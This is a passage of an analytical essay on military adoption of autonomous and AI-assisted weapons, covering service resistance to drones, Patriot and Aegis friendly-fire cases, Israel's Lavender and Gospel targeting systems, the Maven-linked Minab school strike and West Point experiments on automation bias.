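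*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that Chinese defense experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether commanders could trust AI. American and Australian respondents had similar concerns about reliability. Arguments like Sparrow's about what soldiers owe the people they kill seem less prominent in the Chinese work that specialists describe. The writers are often academics or staff officers working under censorship, so their work is weak evidence of what a Chinese drone crew believes.

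### Distrust of subordinates

Unlike democracies, autocratic governments may have a reason to prefer machines. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on Directive 3000.09, argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons could appeal to autocrats because they reduce a ruler's dependence on soldiers, who might refuse orders. A related argument is that generals who think their junior officers make bad decisions have less to lose by giving those decisions to software.

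In the PLA, there is distrust of both commanders' competence and their loyalty. The PLA's own press has complained of "five incapables," meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, discussed this self-criticism in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). The Communist Party also places political commissars alongside commanders to keep units loyal. In October 2025, the Party announced the expulsion of nine senior officers, including a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces.

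But leaders who distrust their subordinates could also distrust a weapon that chooses its own targets, because they can't question it and a junior crew may still decide where to release it. Software that keeps headquarters informed and tells lieutenants what to do would suit them better. Kania has warned that AI could encourage PLA commanders to micromanage, bypassing several levels of command to direct units themselves. Junior officers would then lose their discretion to a general rather than a machine. The result would be closer to Lushenko's "minotaur warfare," in which machines direct soldiers, than to an army of independent robots.

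China's conduct is weak evidence either way, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. In 2019 the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. Such advertising shows what a company wants buyers to believe, but little about the PLA's own orders. Distrust gives Chinese leaders a plausible motive to delegate lethal decisions to machines, but there is no good public evidence that they have done so.

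Democracies can have a similar problem. The RUSI researchers found that British ministers and officials had grown used to being closely involved in individual strikes during counter-terrorism campaigns. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, they would have to leave most decisions to mid-level or even junior commanders and answer for the results on social media. Ministers who could not accept that might also be tempted by weapons whose limits headquarters sets in advance.

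### Russia on paper and in Ukraine

Russia's 2014 military doctrine lists the growing centralization and automation of command over troops and weapons among the features of modern conflict, but it has no rule about who must approve a strike. The defense ministry adopted a separate concept for weapons with AI in 2022. Russia accepts that people remain responsible for such weapons, but maintains in treaty talks that each state should decide what form human control takes. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military robotics, has described a military that keeps operators in control for now but expects its robots to become more independent.

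Russian forces in Ukraine have gone further. According to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. One attack is not enough to establish whether the crew was following doctrine, ignoring it or testing something new. Without a survey of Russian officers, it is also unclear whether any of them objected.

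### Control, legal review and dissent

Commanders in all these armed forces want weapons that do what they intend, because a weapon that attacks the wrong place wastes ammunition and may kill friendly troops. They can want this control without agreeing that a person should choose whom to kill.

Armed forces differ less in their formal rules for legal review than in how far outsiders can scrutinize it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and Britain, Australia, China and Russia are parties to it. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons anyway. British campaigners can criticize the Ministry of Defence's wording, and academics such as Enemark can challenge its definitions before Parliament. Chinese and Russian military lawyers may review weapons carefully, but outsiders have little means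 of finding out or of pressing them to do better.

Armed forces also differ in how freely their officers can object. The Australian Army published criticism of Australian doctrine on The Cove, and the author ended by reminding commanders, "You can say no." Chinese military writers criticize incompetent commanders and unreliable technology, but an officer who publicly refused, on moral grounds, to use a weapon the Party had approved would be challenging the Party's authority over the army. Since 2022 Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces, so its officers' silence about autonomous drones is poor evidence that they approve.

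## Have the armed services resisted autonomous weapons?

American officers can criticize a weapon in print, argue against it in budget meetings and leave it out of their service's plans, so if they share a norm against letting machines decide to kill, it ought to show in which weapons the services have bought and rejected. Pilots are often said to have fought drones for decades to protect their place in the cockpit. A person controlled most of those drones and chose every target, so reluctance to buy them may have had nothing to do with who makes the decision to kill.

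### The Air Force and its pilots

In April 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told officers at the Air University, an Air Force college, that getting more surveillance aircraft to the war zones had been "like pulling teeth" because people were "stuck in old ways of doing business." Three days later, according to the aviation outlet FlightGlobal, he said he had meant the bureaucracy of all the services, not just the Air Force. Gates had also failed in 1992, as head of the CIA, to persuade the Air Force to share the cost of a pilotless aircraft.

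In *Air Force UAVs*, Thomas Ehrhard (2010) looked for cases of pilots obstructing drones between about 1960 and 2000 and found none "of any consequence." By the early 1970s, the Air Force had flown more than 3,400 combat missions with drones, mostly to photograph and probe defenses in Southeast Asia. Ehrhard thinks drones then lost a fair competition with satellites, crewed spy planes and missiles. Before satellite navigation, drones had no cheap way to determine their position, and catching them in midair after a mission cost too much. Arms control treaties with the Soviet Union also kept the Air Force from testing armed drones, so on this account the treaties did more than pilots to keep drones unarmed.

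Ehrhard's conclusion suited his employers, since he was a retired Air Force colonel advising the service's chief of staff, and an institute founded by the Air Force Association published the study. His best evidence is that bomber generals built up the nuclear missile force, which threatened their jobs more than any drone did. They may not have liked the missiles, he writes, but they did not intend to let another service control them. He concedes one prejudice, that combat officers dislike paying for support aircraft. A senior fighter pilot told him that after the budget cuts of the 1990s "we can't afford to have anything but shooters."

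The Air Force moved quickly after Gates complained. That September it announced a separate career track for drone operators, which Gates praised in a speech (Armchair General, *Secretary of Defense Robert M. Gates' Speech, September 29, 2008*, 2008). He later said the service had "significantly expanded its capability," Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force also settled on the name "remotely piloted aircraft," and pilots flew its Predators and Reapers from the ground by stick and rudder (CNAS, *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, 2015).

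Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald wrote *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025) partly to explain why a service run by pilots became the main buyer of pilotless aircraft. At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution in March 2025, Schneider said that fighter pilots "got a bad rap" and pointed out that they had bought most of the drones. One of them, General John Jumper, turned to drones after a difficult search for an airman shot down over Bosnia. Schneider is a former Air Force officer married to a fighter pilot, so she has some sympathy for such pilots. In a review of the book, Hutto draws out the less flattering explanation that the Air Force felt insecure about its independence and took on drone missions to protect it.

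Because people chose the targets throughout this history, the Air Force's early reluctance and later enthusiasm are both poor evidence of whether it had a norm against delegating lethal decisions to machines.

### The Navy's strike drone

Naval aviators have a clearer record of avoiding drones. In the 1960s, the Navy flew a drone helicopter called DASH from destroyers to hunt submarines. Pilots did not want to be involved, so ship's officers operated it as a side duty, often with little training and for only a few months each, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

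Northrop Grumman built the X-47B for the Navy as a demonstrator, and in July 2013 it landed on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. By then the Navy had a program to turn the idea into a working aircraft, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). *Innovation Lost* (Turner and Wickert, 2016) traces how that program shrank.

1. In 2011, the Navy wanted an aircraft that could enter heavily defended airspace, find targets and attack them. A panel of senior officers from all the services approved.
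2. In 2012, the Navy got the same panel to cut the weapons load from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000 and to limit the aircraft to undefended airspace.
3. Congress objected. For 2016, it more than doubled the Navy's budget request and ordered the Navy to build the penetrating version.
4. In February 2016, the Pentagon's budget proposal dropped UCLASS and replaced it with an unmanned tanker to refuel crewed jets. The same proposal bought more crewed Super Hornets and sped up purchases of the F-35.

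Turner and Wickert, who were Air Force students at the National Defense University when they wrote, blame bureaucratic resistance. They argue that the technology was ready, the need was real and funding was available, so the only remaining explanation is the Navy's attachment to crewed strike aircraft. They were judging a rival service, and they wrote within months of the decision.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who made the decision, gave Aerospace America a different account. The Pentagon and the White House had argued for years over three kinds of aircraft: an expensive stealthy bomber, a longer-range drone for hunting terrorists, and a modest scout that stayed out of the way of crewed planes. According to Work, the Navy preferred the scout. When he asked senior officials what the carriers needed most, they told him it was stealth, and that buying F-35s faster would deliver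 it sooner than a new drone could. Work could also afford a tanker, which the carriers needed to free Super Hornets from refueling duty.

Work is unlikely to have been defending piloted aircraft, because he had co-written a 2007 report in favor of unmanned combat aircraft. His cost argument is weaker, since Congress was offering more than the Navy had requested, although a year's development money would not have bought a fleet. A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute (2016) blog called the tanker decision "a good news story" about an institution that was learning. The Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College thought the X-47B's technology might still be some way from autonomous combat. This is compatible with Turner and Wickert's claim that the Navy had proved the hard parts of flying from a carrier, because landing on a deck and fighting require different skills.

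The argument over the Navy's carrier-based drone was about range, stealth, payload and price. *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes a dispute over whether the drone should be mainly for surveillance or for strikes, which delayed the main contract by about three years. The report does not discuss who would choose the drone's targets. Turner and Wickert mention ethical issues only in passing, as something the Navy would resolve through experience.

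Development of the tanker, now called the MQ-25, has also been slow. The Navy signed the first production contract in September 2026 and plans to bring the aircraft into the fleet in 2029, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy and Boeing Ink First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). In November, the program had not yet begun carrier tests but was already considering wider roles for the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* (2026).

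### Three armed robots in Iraq

The Army's concern with SWORDS was safety. The small tracked robot carried a machine gun, which a soldier aimed and fired from a terminal. The Army planned to send 18 to Iraq in 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three arrived, in 2007, and they reportedly never fired in combat.

Robert Quinn, an executive at Foster-Miller, the robot's manufacturer, told National Defense magazine that senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending it on combat missions and had it placed in fixed positions. Quinn wondered why they didn't "just put it on a tripod." He also described a circular problem in which the Army had no tactics for armed robots and could not develop any until it had enough robots to train with.

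The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) claimed that armed robots had turned their guns on US troops, and the story spread worldwide. Kevin Fahey, the Army official it quoted, had described a less dramatic fault: "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move." Unintended movement is still reason enough to keep a machine gun away from troops.

Not all officers in the field shared the generals' caution. The commander of the brigade that received the three robots asked for twenty more, according to StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007), though no reports on how the first three had performed were available yet. The Army planned for another 80 but never fielded them.

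SWORDS is a good example of the objection about control that Selva raised in 2017, but the robot could not make lethal decisions, so the case does not show officers refusing to delegate them.

### The Army's ATLAS notice

The Army itself pushed for the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), which bore more directly on whether to delegate lethal decisions to machines. In February 2019, the Army invited companies to discuss the system, which was meant to help ground vehicle crews find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than they could by hand. After press reports described a plan to turn tanks into AI-powered killing machines, the Army reworded its notice to say that the work remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and did not change policy on autonomy.

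The Army said a soldier would still decide whether to fire, which would make ATLAS closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon. Reporters and campaigners raised the alarm, so the episode is evidence of outside pressure on the Army. Any officers inside the program who objected did not do so publicly. The Army had not mentioned the directive or the soldier's role prominently enough to prevent the misunderstanding, which suggests that its engineers were thinking mainly about speed.

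### Slow buyers in 2025

More recent accounts from inside the Pentagon also describe reluctance that did not rest on moral arguments. Michael Horowitz, who had helped write the 2023 directive, said at the launch of Schneider and Macdonald's book that the Army had been harder to persuade to buy cheap drones in large numbers than the Marines, who were eager but short of money. He added that the Navy had never had a formal acquisition program for an armed drone. The Air Force and Navy were experimenting with low-cost cruise missiles but had not committed to buying any.

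Officers and veterans make the moral case against autonomous weapons in public, as Ramos did in 2026, but their essays don't delay contracts. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is where an officer could delay one on principle, and the Pentagon keeps the outcomes of those reviews secret.

### Why they held back

| Case | What officers held back from | Who chose the targets | Best-supported reason |
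|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drones before 2008 | Buying and crewing enough of them | People | Weak technology at first, then habit and low status |
| DASH helicopter, 1960s | Flying it | People | Pilots' identity |
| Navy strike drone, 2011–16 | A stealthy version for defended airspace | Never settled in public | Cost, and attachment to crewed jets |
| SWORDS, 2007 | Letting it move around in combat | People | Safety |
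| ATLAS, 2019 | Nothing known | People, with software's help | None; critics were outside the Army |

Moral objection has the least support of any explanation in this record. Schneider and Macdonald leave room for it. Rhodes's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* lists acceptance within ethical frameworks of warfare among the factors they say shape investment. But they stress other explanations. Schneider called service identity the "number one reason" the military buys one technology over another. She meant each service's idea of what it is for and which machines, mostly crewed ones, it fights with. The other two influences, a belief that new technology brings sudden revolutions in warfare and a belief that the public will not tolerate American casualties, both push toward removing people.

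*The Hand Behind Unmanned* may overstate the role of identity. Coventry (2026) complains in a review that it barely covers the CIA, which pioneered the Predator and had no corps of fighter pilots to placate. A comparison with the agency would have been a good test of whether identity slowed the services down. Rhodes would have liked more on practical usefulness. Commanders wanted Predators because the drones could watch a road for longer than crewed aircraft could, regardless of anyone's attachment to piloted flight.

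Careers are the part of the identity explanation that predicts how long change will take. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Rosen argued that armed forces change from within, when senior officers who favor a new way of fighting create a route to promotion for younger officers who practice it. Change then takes roughly as long as the younger officers need to reach the top. Barry Posen, another political scientist, argued instead that civilians have to force innovation on soldiers who are attached to existing doctrine.

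The Air Force case fits both theories. Gates applied the outside pressure, and the new career track was the kind of promotion route Rosen described. The carrier drone case fits Rosen's theory better. Congress pushed hard from outside and lost, and Turner and Wickert found no champion of high enough rank inside the Navy. Macdonald also described the Navy's identity as the strongest of any service and the hardest to change.

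Budget competition is hard to separate from professional identity because officers tend to protect the programs that define them. The Navy's UCLASS drone competed for money with the Super Hornet and the F-35, which naval aviators fly. Technical failure is easier to recognize. It explains SWORDS well and much of the Air Force's early history, but it explains UCLASS less well because the X-47B had already worked.

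### Keeping the crew in charge

If a service's resistance fell once a system kept the service's own people and platforms at the center, it probably came from a threat to careers rather than a moral objection to machines making lethal decisions. The Air Force accepted drones that its pilots flew, and the Navy accepted a drone that refuels its jets. Schneider expects the Air Force to welcome armed robots as long as a pilot in a crewed aircraft controls them. In fiscal 2024, collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, became the Air Force's first new drone program of record in almost twenty years.

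The test has a flaw, though, because a remotely piloted aircraft keeps both the pilot's job and a person choosing the targets. The Air Force's change of position is therefore consistent with officers caring only about pilots' jobs, but also with officers caring about who decides to kill. The useful cases are those in which a weapon preserves either the crew's role or a person's decision to kill, but not both.

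Aviators shunned DASH, even though it had a human operator, because it had no place for them. Navy ships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, although it can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles without a person choosing each one. Phalanx protects the ship and threatens nobody's career. The Army has accepted Patriot on similar terms. In these cases, officers were more relaxed about giving up the decision to fire than about losing their role.

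Phalanx and Patriot mostly destroy machines, however, so their acceptance doesn't show how officers would receive a weapon that selected human targets. Land mines complicate the question, because armies used them for generations although a mine kills whoever steps on it. Perhaps few officers thought of a pressure fuse as deciding anything. A decisive case would be an offensive weapon that selected human targets but left crews and platforms in their current roles, and no American service is publicly known to have fielded one.

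Underwater drones may become a case of a service resisting autonomous weapons, at least those that attack ships rather than people. Radio barely works under the sea, so these craft need full autonomy, and Schneider said this is part of why the Navy is reluctant about them. That part of its reluctance is a worry about what the machines would do alone. Schneider also thinks underwater drones are where the Navy should invest most.

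Identity, money and faulty equipment are enough to explain the recorded resistance without a norm about killing. Such a norm could still exist but not yet have been tested.

### Does the motive matter?

Someone who wants fewer autonomous weapons might reply that military resistance slows their adoption whatever the motive. Thirteen years after the X-47B landed on a carrier, the US fleet has no armed carrier drone. A village that such an aircraft might have bombed by mistake is just as safe if the Navy was trying to protect its pilots as it would be if Sparrow's arguments had persuaded the Navy. This reply has some merit, and anyone counting delays should include this one.

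How long officers resist, however, depends on their motive. Those who object because the gun moves unexpectedly will stop objecting when engineers fix it. Those protecting their careers can be won over with better career prospects, and Rosen's theory suggests that the new specialists will be running the service within a generation. Budget objections last until Congress or wartime spending covers the cost. Only officers who think a person should decide whether to kill have a reason to go on resisting a machine that is reliable, affordable and good for promotion.

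Professional identity leads officers to protect the aircraft and ships they are proud to command, but it does little to slow the adoption of munitions that nobody flies. It can also speed up delegation. Turner and Wickert quote Rear Admiral Michael Manazir, then the Navy's director of air warfare, who imagined a single F-35 pilot with three drone wingmen controlling the air along a hundred-mile front. Naval aviators might accept this idea because it would make the pilot more central than ever. But a pilot flying a fighter can't watch three other aircraft as closely as a Predator crew watches one, so the drones would have to make more decisions themselves.

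## Does human judgment survive when automated targeting is used in war?

A weapon can satisfy a rule requiring human control even when the person at the console contributes almost nothing to the decision. The US Army's Patriot air defense system was subject to a rule requiring "positive human control," yet its crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and that officials thought they had met the requirement if there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

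### How Patriot crews came to trust the automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse the system. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

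The Army had told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception, so crews switched to it. The Army was very pleased with Patriot afterward. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks, but couldn't persuade the officials who developed the system and its training. By 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research center. The Army had reversed its policy in eighteen years without anyone having to argue that a machine should decide when to kill.

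The Patriot missile system was poorly suited to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first thirty days, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks they might have countered, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, almost all of them friendly, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The system misidentified a British Tornado jet as a radar-seeking missile, and the Patriot unit destroyed it in what the rules treated as self-defense.

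Commanders then added a human check by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Soon afterward, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused a launch, and the director had in effect approved a strike without knowing it. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The two shootdowns killed three people.

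An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Sparrow described the same unfairness to officers in his 2007 argument about responsibility.

Automatic mode was only part of the problem in the 2003 Patriot friendly-fire incidents. In some of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. The Army's own inquiry criticized training that relied on "rote drills" instead of judgment. Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, so having a person confirm attacks made little difference.

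Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. If that is the main cause, displays and programs would still mislead better-trained crews. A Defense Science Board review blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including Patriot's displays and software and the Army's procedures.

Afterward, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight before a launch, and taught trainees to question how Patriot had classified a target. But it did not lengthen training much, and routine transfers still moved soldiers on before they became proficient. When tests of new software did not follow the script, Hawley saw similar errors again. The biggest change was that the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense. In 2017 it still controlled every Patriot shot.

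### Aegis and the opposite habit

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job on ships and can also fire without human input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that the Navy had built a different culture around it. Several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Crews can also turn on separate preset rules, such as one that identifies aircraft only within a certain area. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence it.

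The Navy's worst Aegis disaster happened because the crew distrusted the system. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off. Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

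A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft could fail, and told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Sailors who learned this would be skeptical of the machine, but not necessarily slower to fire. Patriot crews accepted incorrect information from their system, while the crew of the Vincennes disbelieved correct information from theirs. A few accidents are too little evidence to rank the two cultures by safety, but they suggest that a service's training and default settings determine how much an operator's formal authority matters in practice.

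### Lavender and Gospel

Patriot and Aegis mostly defend against missiles and aircraft. Israel has used software to help find buildings and people to bomb, which is closer to what Selva and Ramos worried about. According to IEMed (2025), a Barcelona research institute, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is used for fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender is used for people. Both are decision-support systems, so Israeli officers still formally approve each strike, but what their approval has involved is disputed.

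According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, Israeli intelligence analysts used to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer validated it before it entered a "target bank." The army's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel targeting system produced 100 a day. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army used up its target bank and turned to Gospel to refill it.

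The most serious allegations come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the Lavender targeting system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled a militant, and at one point listed up to 37,000 people. Officers knew it was right about 90 percent of the time but reportedly spent only seconds on most names, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target and acted as a "rubber stamp," according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). Fortune could not verify these accounts.

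If "90 percent accurate" means that one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking only whether a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man listed because of a wrong phone number.

The Post's more than a dozen sources said analysts spent between three minutes and five hours vetting a recommendation. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and some soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. One person defended halving the work in wartime but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

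The Israeli army calls the main claims "completely false." In a statement first published in 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under its rules, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide on the strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. Neither system may be the only basis for choosing a target.

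Much of this statement describes regulations, whereas the anonymous officers described what soldiers did under pressure, so both could be accurate. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the army has not given them independent access to the systems, as David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024). Omand argued that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with the rules people had set. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on West Point cadets, similarly think that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept, and that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong.

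If Omand is right, people still made the important decision, but they made it once, by setting a threshold, and not for each person on the list. An officer who believes a human should choose whom to kill might find that hard to accept.

The Post also described a change in professional culture. Junior analysts in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had been free to go over their bosses' heads to warn senior commanders. Under leaders who championed AI, the unit shed Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to the technology, and doubled the share of staff in engineering and technical jobs to 60 percent. Reports to senior commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's. Some of the former officers who criticized these changes may have lost influence because of them. But if their account is right, the unit's hiring and promotion weakened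 its norm of speaking up, and commanders could not treat machine recommendations more skeptically because they couldn't identify them.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines sensor data, finds possible targets and presents them to commanders. Kahn and colleagues note that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

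That day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southeastern city of Minab and killed more than 100 children, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Estimates of the total death toll run to more than 170. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were a lawful target, according to Just Security. More than 120 days later, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings.

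Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times reported in March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that the targeting data were out of date, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). One person told reporters that the military had listed the building as a factory and approved it as a target (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mistaken label reportedly came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that officers should check old targeting data against newer satellite imagery, and that they apparently did not do so sufficiently in the rush of the war's first phase.

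Later reports suggest that people in the military had information that could have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but targeters missed the note because their systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

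The claim that AI chose the school is much weaker. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting it. Military Times reported that former military officials blamed people, pointing to outdated data that humans had compiled and fed into Maven.

Even if Maven did not choose the school, it could have contributed by proposing targets faster than before, which gives the people who approve them more to check. That check failed on the war's first day. This explanation is plausible, but no published finding confirms it. Either way, somebody in the American military approved the target, so a human was in the loop. Witnesses at a September hearing in Washington warned that such approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics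 warn*).

### Targets per hour and minutes per check

Whether human approval is meaningful depends partly on the number of reviewers. If T targets arrive each hour and a proper check takes m minutes, a military needs T × m ÷ 60 reviewers working at the same time.

Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes. The reviewer opens a recent image of the site, compares it with the database entry, reads any notes from other analysts and considers who might be inside. A cell of five reviewers could then check at most 20 sites an hour.

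| Targets per hour | Minutes available per target with five reviewers | Reviewers needed for 15-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 42 | 7 | 11 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 30 |

The third row matches Maven's reported 1,000 suggestions in a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. The last row is the Israeli historian Adam Raz's estimate of the rate of strikes in Gaza at the height of the bombing, about two a minute. Analysts may have vetted many of the Gaza targets long before, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

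Above 20 targets an hour, the five reviewers can no longer check each one properly. They can let targets wait, which their commanders will dislike, or shorten the checks. Approval becomes a formality when reviewers have too little time to find the mistakes that matter. Twenty seconds might be enough to see that a target is a woman, but not to find out that a building listed as a factory has become a school.

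The last column also shows that commanders can avoid this problem, since 30 reviewers is a small number for a modern military. Israel's target center had about 300 soldiers working around the clock, according to the Post. Working in three equal shifts and only vetting targets, they could have spent 50 minutes on each one even at two strikes a minute. The number of targets alone would therefore not have forced anyone to approve them in seconds, but a shortage of people with the authority to approve them could have, because one officer clearing 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests other likely reasons for hurried reviews: automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and tired analysts.

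Armed forces often value these systems because they save staff. With 1,000 targets a day, 20 people working in three shifts could give each target less than ten minutes of staff time, even if they had no other work, while 2,000 people could give each one 16 hours. If a commander uses software to cut staff and then strikes more targets, both changes reduce the time available for judging each target.

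An armed force could test whether its reviews work by counting rejections. If one proposal in ten is wrong and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they miss at least nine out of ten errors. The Pentagon's operational testing office could run this count, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may defer to the machine even when they have enough time. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, the only military participants in the experiments described here. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. In most rounds the cadet then received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether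 it was right.

The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. They came from the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In that larger group, automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew a lot.

The main results cover the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9 percent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Both groups erred much more often by rejecting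 correct advice, which happened in about 45 percent of the rounds.

These results give some hope that military education protects judgment. Cadets did not follow the machine blindly, although surveys have found them fairly trusting of AI. But the experiment could not establish that their training was the reason, because cadets were better at the task from the start. In practice rounds they were correct 77 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for civilians, who were barely better than guessing.

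The design also makes automation bias less likely than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, so switching to the machine's answer meant admitting a mistake. A system that proposes targets gives its answer first, and the officer may never form a separate one. The cadets also had no commander waiting for more targets. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could call for more trust in AI than it deserves, in which case a well-calibrated individual would not help much.

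Better software can make this problem worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Patriot's record in 1991 had a similar effect on the Army.

There is less evidence on whether people feel less responsible when a machine advises them. The cadet experiment measured changed answers and trust, but not who felt responsible for a mistake. Kahn and colleagues also cite other psychological research that found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This could matter for supervised weapons, whose operator can allow an attack by doing nothing. An operator might feel less responsible for a strike they failed to stop than for one they ordered, but testing this would take an experiment with weapon crews. The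 reprimand recommended for the Patriot officer suggests that the Army does not always blame inaction less than action.

### Human error and software that adds checks

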